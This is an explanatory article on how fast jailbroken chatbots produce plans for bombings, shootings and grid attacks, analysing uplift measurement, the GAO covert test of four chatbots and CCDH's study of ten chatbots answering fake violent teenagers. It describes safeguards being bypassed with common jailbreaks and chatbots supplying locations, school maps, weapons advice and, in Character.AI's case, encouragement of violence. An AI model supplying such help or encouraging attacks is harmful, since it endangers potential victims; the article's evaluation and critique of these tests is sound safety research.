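# How fast jailbroken AI models and agents produce plans for violence, and how much those plans help an attacker

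## What is being timed, and what counts as help

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini normally refuse to help plan a bombing or a shooting. Researchers, government auditors and journalists have tested how firm those refusals are, how long it takes to get past them, and what the chatbot supplies afterwards. Fewer studies have addressed the harder question of whether the chatbot's answer makes a person more able to do harm than a search engine would. News coverage tends not to distinguish between these findings. A headline saying that an AI planned an attack in hours may be based on a test in which the chatbot merely failed to refuse, or on one in which an expert read the document it produced and found it plausible.

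It helps to distinguish the user's stated intent, the model's output and what the user does with it. Stated intent is the purpose a user declares or implies in a request, whether or not it is true. A tester may claim to be planning a massacre with no intention of carrying one out, and a real attacker may hide his purpose by asking only innocent-sounding questions. The model produces text or, in some systems, a series of actions. What the user can then do depends on his skill, money, patience and luck, and a transcript of the conversation contains almost no information about them.

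### Refusals, jailbreaks and agents

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. That writing includes chemistry, crime reporting and military history, so the model can produce text about violence as readily as text about gardening. Developers then train the model further to decline dangerous requests, and many also run separate programs, called classifiers, that screen users' requests and the model's replies. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) outlines an imagined developer's defenses, including identity checks and bans on accounts that keep making suspicious requests.

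Safety training makes a model likely to refuse a harmful request but does not guarantee it. The model can judge a request only from the conversation, and a toxicologist, a novelist and a poisoner may all type the same sentence. A jailbreak is any way of getting a model to answer a request that its safety training or filters would otherwise block. Some jailbreaks work on a single question, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole range of forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by that government body, records a universal jailbreak for every system tested. Safeguards are also uneven enough that some malicious requests get an answer without a jailbreak.

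Developers publish open-weight models as files that anyone with enough computing power can run and alter. Cheap, basic techniques can remove the trained refusals, leaving a stripped model, which has no refusals to get past. The original developer cannot repair the stripped model, ban its users or see what they ask.

Unlike the systems discussed so far, which only answer, an agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to take a series of actions towards a goal. The model writes an instruction, surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next instruction, often for many rounds without a person stepping in. In Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, Kevin Walsh, who directs technology audits at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explained the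 difference by saying that a chatbot can plan a holiday and an agent could one day book it. That prediction is already out of date, since people now entrust agents with jobs as serious as transferring assets. The difference matters for misuse because a chatbot's advice does harm only if somebody understands it and manages to follow it, whereas an agent may do some of the work itself.

### Four durations

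In an invented example, an untrained attacker working alone spends three hours one Saturday getting a chatbot past its refusals. The chatbot then produces the reply he wanted in twenty seconds. Parts of the reply are vague or wrong, so he spends his evenings for the next two weeks checking it, asking more questions and fitting the answers to a place and a date. He then has an operational plan, meaning one specific enough to act on, with a target, a method, a time and the sequence of steps. Carrying it out takes him another four months, because he has to obtain what the plan requires, learn to use it, and start again when he fails, all without being noticed.

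A reporter could truthfully write that the AI produced the text in twenty seconds, that the jailbreak took three hours, or that the man had a plan in two weeks. Only the twenty seconds measures the model's speed, and it is the least informative figure because every chatbot writes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute found that models generate detailed laboratory protocols in seconds, while a human expert needs several hours.

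The time needed to get past refusals varies far more. The UK AI Security Institute tested two leading systems released six months apart, and finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert effort on one and more than 7 hours on the other. Cost varies too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that two of four leading models were jailbroken for under $300, while the safeguards on the other two held. These figures depend on the safeguard and the tester's skill, and they don't measure the quality of the answers a model gives once jailbroken.

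Assembling the plan is the stage that press accounts most often combine with the others. The under-12-hour figure in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* is the time its investigators took to get usable information from each of four chatbots. They also used outside sources and their own experience to put the plans together, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

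There are few hard numbers on how long it takes to carry out a plan, since nobody can run the experiment. Clymer and colleagues define a misuse attempt as more than two weeks of effort toward large-scale harm by a novice with under $30,000 to spend. They assumed these figures for modeling and did not measure them, but the definition at least puts an attempt on a scale of weeks, compared with seconds and hours for the earlier stages.

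A chatbot can speed up planning a lot while shortening the whole attack timeline much less. Suppose the invented attacker would have needed six weeks to assemble his plan from books and search results, and the chatbot cut that to two. Planning went three times as fast, but execution still took about 17 weeks, so the total fell from about 23 weeks to 19, a saving of 17 percent. If the chatbot also helped him through his failures during those 17 weeks, the saving would be larger, but a study that timed only the planning would not measure that extra saving.

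This arithmetic leaves out that some people give up. Someone who would persist for at most 20 weeks fails without the chatbot and succeeds with it, so a modest time saving can turn an abandoned attempt into a finished one. Clymer and colleagues include this in their risk estimate. They combine a curve relating time spent to the chance of success with a distribution of how long novices are willing to keep trying, then calculate how much the hours lost to safeguards reduce the chance of success. If jailbreaking takes more time than the answers save, the model doesn't help the attacker, however good the answers are.

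Each stage takes a different share of the total time when a crime happens entirely on computers. An agent can gather information, assemble the plan and execute the steps in one run, so the last stage may take hours instead of months. Times measured for physical attack plans therefore don't apply to computer intrusions, or vice versa.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is how much better or faster a person does a task with the model than with the other sources available to them. The baseline is what the same people would achieve without the model, usually with internet search alone. A person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without the model, so researchers compare groups. In a randomized trial, they assign participants to groups by chance, which makes it likely that a difference in results comes from the model rather than from differences between the people in each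 group.

If *p*₀ is the share of people who succeed at baseline and *p*₁ the share who succeed with the model, uplift can mean the difference, *p*₁ − *p*₀, or the ratio, *p*₁ / *p*₀. The two can give opposite impressions, as these invented trials show.

| Task | Succeed without the model | Succeed with the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard | 20 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 10 percentage points | 1.5 |
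| Very hard | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 0.03 percentage points | 4 |
| Easy | 80 in 100 | 90 in 100 | 10 percentage points | 1.1 |

The very hard task has by far the largest ratio, but the model adds only three successes for every 10,000 people who try. On the easy task, one person in ten succeeds because of the model, although the ratio looks negligible. For a fixed number of attempts, the difference determines the number of extra successes, so a ratio without its baseline cannot support a claim about danger. A tiny difference may still matter if each success would kill thousands. It would also matter more if the model drew in people who would otherwise never have tried. Both columns leave out this effect because a trial fixes the number of participants in advance.

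Odds ratios are easy to misread in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute reports that non-experts using models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are successes divided by failures, so this does not mean that 4.7 times as many people succeeded. An odds ratio of 4.7 would raise a success rate of 1 percent to about 4.5 percent, 20 percent to 54 percent, and 50 percent to 82 percent, which is only 1.6 times the baseline.

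The choice of baseline can determine how much a model appears to help. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI completed most of the protocol, which left little room for a model to improve on their results. The opposite error is to compare the model with no help, even though an attacker could use a search engine. Members of a control group may also secretly use a chatbot, which shrinks the measured effect.

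Authors also disagree about the word "uplift". Clymer and colleagues use it to mean the expected harm with the safeguarded model deployed minus the expected harm if the developer had never deployed it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because it implies improvement, and prefers "treatment effect", which can be zero or negative. The objection applies here because confident but wrong instructions could leave a novice worse off than a search would have. Results from the trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons collected in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) range from no significant difference to a fourfold gain in accuracy.

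### Five levels of evidence

The weakest finding, level 1, is that the model did not refuse, which testers call compliance. They can easily count it over thousands of requests, but it doesn't show whether the reply contained anything useful. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 replies from models that answered harmful requests with deliberate errors instead of refusing. Five existing kinds of automated grader scored between 57 and 96 percent of these replies as successful jailbreaks. Their own stricter grader still passed 42 percent.

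At level 2 the model gave specific content, such as names, steps and a schedule. An operational plan stays at this level until somebody checks it, because a plan can be specific and wrong. Putting the steps in the wrong order can be enough to ruin it. Wu and colleagues rearranged 137 ordinary how-to procedures so that at least one step came before something it depended on. StrongREJECT, a widely used grader, changed its verdict on 1.5 percent of the procedures it had first passed. Wu and colleagues also rechecked answers that earlier work had counted as successful jailbreaks, and rejected between 22 and 51 percent of them on three of four public benchmarks. Their check relies on a language model with web search, and no one tried the procedures out, so the true share of faulty answers could be higher or lower.

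Level 3 requires people who know the subject to judge the plan workable. Their judgment resolves the doubt about correctness, at least for the parts they can safely check. It does not show that the model made the difference, because they have no plan made without the model to compare. It also does not show that a novice could follow the plan, because experts fill gaps from experience, sometimes without noticing. The UK AI Security Institute gives a similar warning about its own jailbreak results, saying that compliance "may not be indicative of risk" because it does not capture whether the information is accurate or accessible to a novice.

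Level 4 is the first level with a comparison group, and it requires that plans made with the model score higher than plans made without it. The institute's protocol result is at this level. If the researchers assigned people randomly and kept the control group away from chatbots, the model caused the higher scores. But the scores may partly reflect style, because models write fluently and at length, and graders may reward that. Even if the plans did improve, the months of work needed to carry them out remain untested.

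Level 5 is the strongest level that researchers can ethically reach. It means that people with the model completed real tasks more often than people without it. The tasks are harmless stand-ins, and the participants are volunteers who are given a workplace and have nothing to hide. An attacker has to want to carry out the attack, find his own materials, and avoid attention. A level 5 result therefore shows that the model makes people more able to complete part of the path to an attack. Researchers don't know how many people would use that ability, or whether they would complete the remaining steps.

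Real crimes do not fit on this scale. A case in which an attacker consulted a chatbot involves someone who intended harm and acted on it, which no experimental trial can reproduce. But the case has no baseline, because nobody can rerun the crime without the chatbot to see whether the attacker would have succeeded anyway.

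## The US government's covert test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, posed as ordinary users and got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to supply information for attacks in American cities. The report, *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814), is dated 16 October 2026, and GAO released it on 18 November. The claim that chatbots can plan a terrorist attack in under 12 hours comes from this test.

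### Four platforms and two scenarios

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, requested the work. She wanted to know how people could use commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security or the economy, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). GAO normally reviews federal agencies and recommends changes to them. This report has no recommendations because the products belong to private companies.

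GAO used survey and web-traffic data to choose four widely used US platforms. It worked with its internal experts to choose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to do economic damage. It then randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Some of those names cover several releases, so the list doesn't identify the exact models tested.

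GAO randomly assigned chatbots to scenarios, but did not randomly assign people to work with or without a chatbot. Randomizing the scenarios kept the investigators from pairing a platform they thought weak with a task they thought easy. The platforms still weren't comparable, because those in the bomb and grid scenarios had different tasks and the investigators tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Even a difference between two platforms with the same task could be due to chance. GAO calls the platforms A to D and doesn't disclose which company's product is which.

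All four platforms resisted to some degree. Both platforms in the bomb scenario refused at first but later gave the investigators what they asked for, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. One platform in the grid scenario initially refused to explain how to acquire the necessary materials, then explained it. GAO attributes its success to common bypass techniques and withheld its prompts so that nobody could reuse them.

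Each platform proposed a method and a particular location in a major US city, and some supplied maps or images. Both bomb plans included an exact date and time and advice on avoiding police attention. One grid plan specified only a season, and according to FedScoop, the other had no timing. Without a specific time, neither grid plan clearly qualifies as an operational plan.

GAO's published results table shows that Platform C's grid plan relied on a drone and Platform D's on firearms. Several news outlets also reported one drone plan and one firearms plan, but FedScoop wrote incorrectly that both relied on drones.

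### The 12-hour figure

GAO says each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours to generate the attack plans. Its summary doesn't give the individual times, so any one platform could have taken one hour or eleven. The investigators made only one attempt per platform, so the results don't show how much the time would change if they tried again. GAO cautions that the time could vary for many reasons, including the topic and the user's experience.

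The users in this test were professional investigators. A beginner might not know the bypass techniques, might settle for a vague answer, or might miss a wrong one, and any of these could slow him down or leave him with a worse plan. But an attacker could spend weeks on the conversation instead of 12 hours. The 12-hour figure is best read as evidence of how quickly skilled people could do this with the chatbots of that spring.

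Four successes in four tests also leave the true success rate uncertain. If each test had only a 47 percent chance of success, all four would still succeed about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), the conventional cut-off for ruling out a value. The result is therefore evidence against low success rates, but it is consistent with any rate from about one half to 100 percent. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats four products and two scenarios as repeats of a single test. Each product was tested once and produced one success, which would happen one time in twenty even if its true success rate were 5 percent.

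The 12 hours cover generating the plans. GAO describes its verification work separately, and an attacker would also have to do some version of that work or risk using a wrong plan. The figure also excludes the time needed to carry out an attack, and it is only one input to an estimate of risk.

GAO also compared the chatbots' planning time with that of other methods. In the report, as quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), GAO acknowledges that the details "were not novel" and that many are on the internet, but writes that plans that "could have taken weeks or months" took hours with AI. In the summary on its website, GAO omits "could have" and says the platforms produced viable plans within hours, rather than weeks or months.

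Neither version is based on a measurement, because GAO did not have investigators plan the same attacks with only a search engine. Suppose, as an invented example, that GAO had recorded 12 working hours of planning with a chatbot. That same result would mean a time saving of 40 percent if equally skilled investigators needed 20 hours with search alone, but 94 percent if they needed 200.

GAO also wrote that the platforms could raise ideas that basic research would not readily turn up. This matters because an attacker can search only for things he has already thought of. But GAO had no baseline for this comparison either.

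### How much of each plan came from the chatbot

GAO's summary attributes the plans to the platforms, but the full report describes a larger role for the investigators, who assembled the plans from the platforms' answers, outside sources and their own experience, as MeriTalk reported. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, argued in its response that GAO had not consistently separated ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO replied by pointing to additional information in its methodology and by saying that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that could be used in an attack.

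GAO answered a narrower question than OpenAI asked. ChatGPT may well have supplied usable information, but the investigators may have supplied the parts that turned it into a plan. A skilled person decides which questions to ask and in what order, recognizes a useless answer and asks again, and fills gaps from memory. None of this shows in a finished document. His questions can also contain information. If he asks whether a particular approach would work and the chatbot confirms it, the approach appears in the transcript as part of the chatbot's answer, although he thought of it.

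GAO's published material partly shows which elements of the plans came from people and which came from the chatbots. GAO's experts chose the type of attack, so the general idea in each test came from people. In the results table, the method and the location are attributed to the chatbots. The chatbots probably supplied some of the details too, because the mistakes described below include a map with roads in the wrong places, which experienced investigators are unlikely to have drawn. The public evidence doesn't show who worked out the order of the steps or who resolved contradictions between answers.

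GAO could have addressed this by marking the source of every element in each plan. It could also have asked an outside expert to judge the chatbot's answers and the finished plan separately for each test. Either approach would have shown how much the investigators added without GAO having to publish dangerous details.

A person with no relevant background could get a similar result if the chatbots contributed most of it, but not if the investigators' experience was essential. In that case, the test shows only that chatbots can assist people who already know a good deal. Hassan said publicly that a terrorist could log on and, in under 12 hours, "walk away with a concrete playbook", which assumes that the chatbots contributed most of the result. GAO's test included only people with an investigator's training, so it can't support a claim about every terrorist.

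### How GAO judged the plans viable

GAO concluded that the plans were "largely viable" after its staff did their own research, visited sites, carried out surveillance and interviewed experts. For the bomb plans, they consulted a bomb squad commander from a major metropolitan area's fire department. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who led the work, told Cybernews that his team showed the instructions to the commander, who confirmed that the device would detonate. In an interview GAO published the day it released the report, Walsh said experts had also confirmed that the grid attacks would have an effect.

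This is level 3 evidence, an expert judgment that a plan is workable, but only for the parts that GAO checked. GAO modified some verification steps for safety and did not test every instruction. The commander's confirmation also applies only to a correctly built device, and a novice might build it incorrectly. GAO acknowledged that an attack's success would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms supplied, and that it had assessed only whether the information could help with planning.

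GAO wrote that if its staff had been malicious "and carried out the plans generated by AI", they could have caused grave harm. This is the report's most alarming sentence, and it is easy to misread because it assumes that the attackers carry out the plans, a stage that nobody tested.

GAO also found errors in the chatbots' answers. IBTimes UK reported that one plan proposed a date that did not match any scheduled event, and that other answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. According to CBS News, the roads were in the wrong places in one case, and in another, high walls would have made the targets hard to see.

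Walsh's comments are hard to reconcile with the error in the date. He told Cybernews that the grid plans had some problems but that the two platforms in the bomb scenario were "free of hallucinations", meaning that they made nothing up. Yet only the bomb plans had exact dates, which a chatbot had chosen because events on those days would draw crowds, so the date without an event almost certainly came from a bomb plan. Walsh may have been referring only to the construction of the device, which the commander reviewed, and not to the whole plan.

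Some of these mistakes would hinder an attacker more than others. Anyone can check an event calendar, and a visit to the site would reveal a wall or a misplaced road. Mistakes like these would delay him and might expose him, but they wouldn't necessarily stop him. An error in technical instructions could be much harder for a novice to find, and GAO's partial checks are less informative about errors of that kind. The errors do show that the chatbots had not produced finished plans in under 12 hours, since somebody still had to check the plans against the real world and correct them.

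### What the companies disputed

All four companies sent written responses to GAO and said they had improved their safeguards since the spring. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the test's design in the most detail. It accepted, as CBS News reported, that a persistent tester who lied about his reasons could extract harmful material. But it argued that GAO had no measure of uplift because GAO had not established what its investigators could have achieved without a model. Anthropic also objected to comparing platforms that had faced different scenarios.

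GAO conceded most of this, agreeing that the tests captured one point in time, were too few for statistical significance, and did not support comparisons among the platforms. It also accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful, but replied that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of the investigation. That scope is reasonable for a test of safeguards, but it weakens GAO's own claim of a speed advantage, that AI reduced weeks or months of planning to hours. Other researchers have run attack-planning trials with the baseline that GAO lacked.

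Anthropic also wrote that it could not verify the findings, and it asked for enough detail to reproduce them and possibly strengthen its safeguards. GAO shared findings with the companies on request, according to ABC News, but kept the prompts out of the public report. Leaving them out makes the report safer to publish but prevents independent researchers from repeating the test. Walsh said there had been "rigorous internal debate" at GAO over whether to release the work.

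OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had usually behaved well. It reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and found that three, less than 1 percent, fell short of its policies. OpenAI then gave the same requests to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. It also refused the requests that had led to the three bad responses.

Walsh described a similar review without naming the company. The company had told GAO that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third received benign answers, a third were refused, and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. Judging by the total, the company seems to have been OpenAI, though Walsh did not confirm this. He thought the company was "almost showing off" its safeguards and pointed out that the investigators had still obtained what they wanted.

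OpenAI and GAO can both be right because they measured different things. OpenAI measured the share of responses that broke its rules, while GAO tested whether a persistent user eventually succeeded. If each of 325 requests independently had a 3-in-325 chance of producing a bad response, the chance of at least one would be about 95 percent. Real requests aren't independent, since a user learns from each refusal and changes the next question, but the calculation shows why a low failure rate per response offers limited protection against someone who keeps asking. If all 325 responses came from one test of under 12 hours, the investigators received a response about every two minutes.

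The benign answers may also matter more than their label implies. Under OpenAI's published rules, its models should refuse when the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate otherwise. A user who hides his intent can therefore get an answer that complies with the rules and use it in a plan, and a count of rule-breaking responses would miss that contribution. However, harmless-looking information is also the kind that a search engine is most likely to supply, so these answers may have given an attacker little extra help.

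The replay on GPT-6 Astra is encouraging but limited evidence. OpenAI ran it, using requests that investigators had written in response to an older model's behavior. A real user who met a new refusal would try something else. To find out whether the newer model resists such attempts, testers would have to start again with the same amount of time and freedom to adapt. OpenAI's spokesperson made a broader claim to the press that the company had made "considerable safety improvements" since the test, including in its GPT-6 models, and Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings after ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok* (2026) repeated it.

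Google, which makes Gemini, likewise responded that GAO had tested earlier models and that it continued to improve them. GAO's concession that its tests captured one point in time applies to this objection too. About seven months passed between testing and publication, long enough for companies to replace their models, so the report is weak evidence about what the same platforms would do in November. But GAO did not run a second round of tests, and the companies' statements don't establish that the new safeguards would stop its investigators.

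SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, objected that it applies different moderation policies to different users and regards the paid, US-based accounts GAO used as lower risk than free or foreign ones. GAO's result may therefore not hold for users with free accounts or those connecting from abroad. An attacker inside the United States, however, could pay for a subscription. GAO did not vary the type of account, and the objection suggests that future tests should. GAO cautioned that its results were not statistically representative.

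### Suspensions and deleted chats

Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers of protection because it assumes any single one can fail. One layer that comes after refusal is detecting suspicious conversations and acting against the users. GAO's test provides some evidence about this layer, but from only four cases.

One company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether they did this for safety reasons or because of errors. Scripps News reported that both platforms in the grid scenario later removed some of the information they had given. If these were the same removals, then one of the two platforms in the bomb scenario suspended the account, and the other neither suspended an account nor removed any chat history.

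In its summary, GAO lists account suspension among the safeguards that its prompts triggered and that it circumvented. This is misleading, because the suspension came after the test and so did not hinder it. Deleting a chat afterwards also does little against a user who has saved a copy.

A late suspension could still help in a real case, because carrying out a physical attack may take weeks or months after the planning is finished, and a company that recognizes the danger in that time could warn the police. The suspension itself only cuts off further help from that account. Whether a warning would come in time depends on how quickly the company reviews the conversation and whether it can identify the user. GAO's test didn't measure either.

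### The response in Congress

Hassan requested the report as the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee. Her party won control of both chambers in the November elections, and she will chair the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee when the new Congress begins in January 2027. She has said that one of the committee's first hearings will examine the risks of AI to homeland security and critical infrastructure. She has called for legislation and raised the possibility of requiring companies to test models for safety before releasing them. She also wants companies to update their safeguards regularly and report illegal activity to law enforcement.

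GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of all four products with common techniques, which supports the case for outside testing. The late suspension and the unexplained deletions are reasons to ask the companies when they alert the police. But Hassan's prediction that, unless Congress acts, a major AI-assisted attack is a matter of "when, not if" goes beyond what GAO measured. Supporting that prediction would require evidence about how many people intend to attack, how many would use a chatbot, and how often the chatbot would change the outcome.

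A Republican request to GAO addresses part of that gap. In a letter dated 17 March 2026, Representative Pfluger (2026) asked what is known about how AI has changed violent extremists' ability to conduct terrorist activities. He also asked how AI has affected the work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies, and how those agencies cooperate with technology companies. To answer, GAO would have to draw on evidence from real extremists and investigations, which its covert test did not examine.

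The House had already passed a bill sponsored by Pfluger that would require the Department of Homeland Security to annually assess the threat from terrorist groups that use generative AI. At the time of his letter, the bill was waiting in the Senate committee that Hassan will chair, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*. If the Senate doesn't pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

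## Ten chatbots tested by researchers posing as violent teenagers

In November and December 2025, before GAO's test, researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns to hold technology companies accountable, posed as teenagers who seemed to be planning violence. Unlike GAO's investigators, they used no jailbreaks and did not keep asking until they got what they wanted. CCDH published the results on 11 March 2026 in a report called *Killer Apps*, the source of the widely repeated finding that eight in ten chatbots help users plan attacks.

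### Four questions per conversation

The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, and two services for chatting with invented characters or companions, Character.AI and Replika. They posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland, according to The Star's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* (2026). Cueto, in *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks*, says only that the fake profiles included minors. If the researchers used adult profiles for some products, they did not test all ten under the same conditions.

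The researchers used 18 scenarios, nine for each country. These included school shootings, stabbings, assassinations and bombings with political or religious motives, according to The Indian Express' *From school maps to metal shrapnel*. Each conversation followed a script of four questions. The first two suggested that the user was thinking about violence, and the last two asked for practical help (Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*). The user typically began with anger or distress, moved on to past attacks, and then asked about a place and a weapon. The researchers also planted clues such as racist remarks and antisemitic ideas, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

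The last two questions would often be ordinary on their own. A new parent might want a map of a school, and a hunter might ask which rifle to buy.

The researchers ran each combination twice and got 720 replies. That total is consistent with scoring only the replies to the two practical questions (10 chatbots × 18 scenarios × 2 runs × 2 questions = 720). Each chatbot would then have contributed 72 scored replies from 36 conversations.

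### What counted as assistance

The researchers counted a reply as assistance if it contained "actionable information" and as a refusal if it withheld such information. About 5 percent of replies were neither. In slides for a briefing in May, Kaun (2026), CCDH's head of public affairs, listed three kinds of actionable information: where to buy weapons near a particular place, which weapons are best for mass harm, and maps or layouts of schools and political offices.

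The researchers scored discouragement separately from assistance. They looked at whether a chatbot recognized the user's intentions and consistently tried to talk him out of an attack, according to the report's key findings, as copied in the blog post *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. A chatbot could therefore refuse to help without discouraging the user, or discourage him and still help.

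Assisted replies varied a lot in seriousness. ChatGPT gave campus maps of a high school to a user who had shown an interest in school violence. Gemini told a user who had been discussing attacks on synagogues which of two materials would wound people more severely. Each counts as one assisted reply, although the maps could probably be found with a search and Gemini's answer is direct advice on hurting people. The percentage of assisted replies measures how often a chatbot gave something usable, without accounting for how useful it was.

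A reply scored as assistance is stronger evidence than a failure to refuse, because the scoring required actionable content. It belongs at level 2, which covers specific content that nobody has shown to be correct. The key findings include no check of whether the maps, shops and weapon comparisons were accurate.

### Which products refused

The chatbots assisted in 75.8 percent of replies and refused in 18.9 percent, according to AI Productivity's *Study*. The rates were almost the same for US and Irish accounts. Gizmodo reports 76 percent assistance and 20 percent refusal for the US accounts, which implies about 76 and 18 percent for the Irish ones.

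The chatbots differed widely. Perplexity assisted in all of its replies and Meta AI in 97 percent. Claude refused in 68 percent (49 of 72) and My AI in 54 percent. ChatGPT refused in 37.5 percent, according to The Daily Perspective's *Chatbots Fail Teens Planning Violence, Study Finds* (2026). Claude, My AI and ChatGPT together made about 115 of the roughly 136 refusals in the test. The other seven refused roughly 4 percent of the time, so the overall refusal rate of 19 percent describes hardly any of the products well.

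The phrase "eight in ten" can also be misread. It means that eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their replies. The share of requests that succeeded is a separate figure, though it happens to be close. The summary of the report in beSpacific's *Killer Apps* says that Claude and My AI "consistently refused", but My AI refused only 54 percent of the time.

Gizmodo called the experiment limited in its statistical rigor, and the number of replies tested for each product is small. Perplexity assisted in all 72 replies, which would rule out a true assistance rate below about 96 percent if the replies were independent. But replies in the same conversation are related, as are runs of the same script. Counting only the 18 scenarios as independent lowers that bound to about 85 percent. This is still far above the rate for Claude, which assisted in 31 percent of replies according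 to Voronoi, but the study is too small to rank products with similar rates.

The chatbots discouraged the user less often than they refused to help. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that they did so in 12 percent of replies on average. Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent of its replies, which leaves an average of about 5 percent for the other nine products. Claude also discouraged the user more often than it withheld help, so if both rates refer to the same 72 replies, at least five of them discouraged the user and still helped him.

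Character.AI was the only product that explicitly encouraged violence, which it did in seven cases while playing a character from a Japanese comic. In six of the seven, according to The Indian Express, it also helped with the planning. In one case it displayed a notice that it had filtered the content, but only after the encouragement had appeared on the screen. Encouragement is a different danger from information because it could make a person more willing to attack without making them more able to.

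### A warning sign, then an ordinary question

Most of the chatbots did not connect a warning sign early in a conversation with an ordinary-looking question a few lines later. Some responded to the distress when it came up, then supplied the address or the weapons advice anyway.

The chatbots probably had enough information to refuse, since a model normally receives the whole conversation with each new message, and these conversations were only four questions long. But a filter that screens messages one at a time would check the request for a map on its own, and a model whose safety training consisted mostly of single, openly dangerous requests may in effect do the same. To refuse, the model has to give the first two messages enough weight to change its answer to the fourth.

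Gizmodo printed one of Claude's refusals. The user had asked where to buy a common type of knife, a question that would not have justified a refusal on its own. Claude listed his earlier questions about revenge, past attacks and a particular school in the same city, called the pattern worrying, and gave him the numbers of crisis services.

One example doesn't show how often the earlier messages changed the reply. To measure that, the researchers would have needed control conversations, in which a user asks the same two practical questions without the two warning signs. The test conversations account for all 720 replies, so there were no controls. Claude and My AI may therefore have refused some requests that they would have refused from any user. Without controls, the test also can't detect excessive caution. A chatbot that refused to give anybody a map of a school would get a perfect score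 but be useless to parents who needed one. A later benchmark has measured how much the user's stated purpose changes the answer.

Claude's refusals show that a commercial chatbot can do much better than most of its competitors did, but Claude still assisted in nearly a third of its replies, even though the user made no effort to hide what he was thinking about. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, concluded from Claude's results that the risk is "entirely preventable" and that the technology to prevent it exists, but no chatbot in this test prevented it entirely.

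The refusal rates are also weak evidence of how the chatbots would respond to a more determined user. Judging by the published design, the researchers followed the script and, unlike GAO's investigators, did not argue with refusals. An attacker could also get around any safeguard that relies on context by leaving out the warning signs or asking the practical questions in a new chat. Better use of context would mostly stop people who reveal their intentions, perhaps because they are young, distressed or acting on impulse. Such people exist, and CCDH's slides cite the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, whose perpetrator OpenAI had already banned for her conversations with ChatGPT.

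### "Within minutes"

In his introduction to the report, Ahmed presented it as showing that a vague impulse can become "a more detailed, actionable plan" within minutes. Malay Mail also attributed "within minutes" to the study in the headline of *‘Happy shooting!’* (2026).

CCDH's key findings give no times, and neither do Kaun's slides on *Killer Apps*. Her slides do give times for an earlier CCDH study, *Fake Friend* (2025), in which researchers posed as three 13-year-olds and talked to ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. That study lists harmful replies by the minute they appeared, from 2 to 72 minutes into the conversation. Khaleej Times' *AI chatbots offer children harm as if it were help* (2026) reported that Ahmed used the same phrase at a conference in April about *Fake Friend*, where it was based on measurements.

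The phrase is almost certainly true of the length of the conversations in *Killer Apps*. A user who spent two minutes on each of four questions would finish in eight minutes. But the time it takes to hold a short conversation is not the same as the time it takes to get from an impulse to a plan, for two reasons.

The researchers had done much of the planning before the conversation began. Their scripts fixed the kind of attack and the order of the questions. In the examples Gizmodo printed, the user names the school or the city. A real teenager with only a vague impulse would have to make those choices, with or without the chatbot's help, and nobody knows how long that would take.

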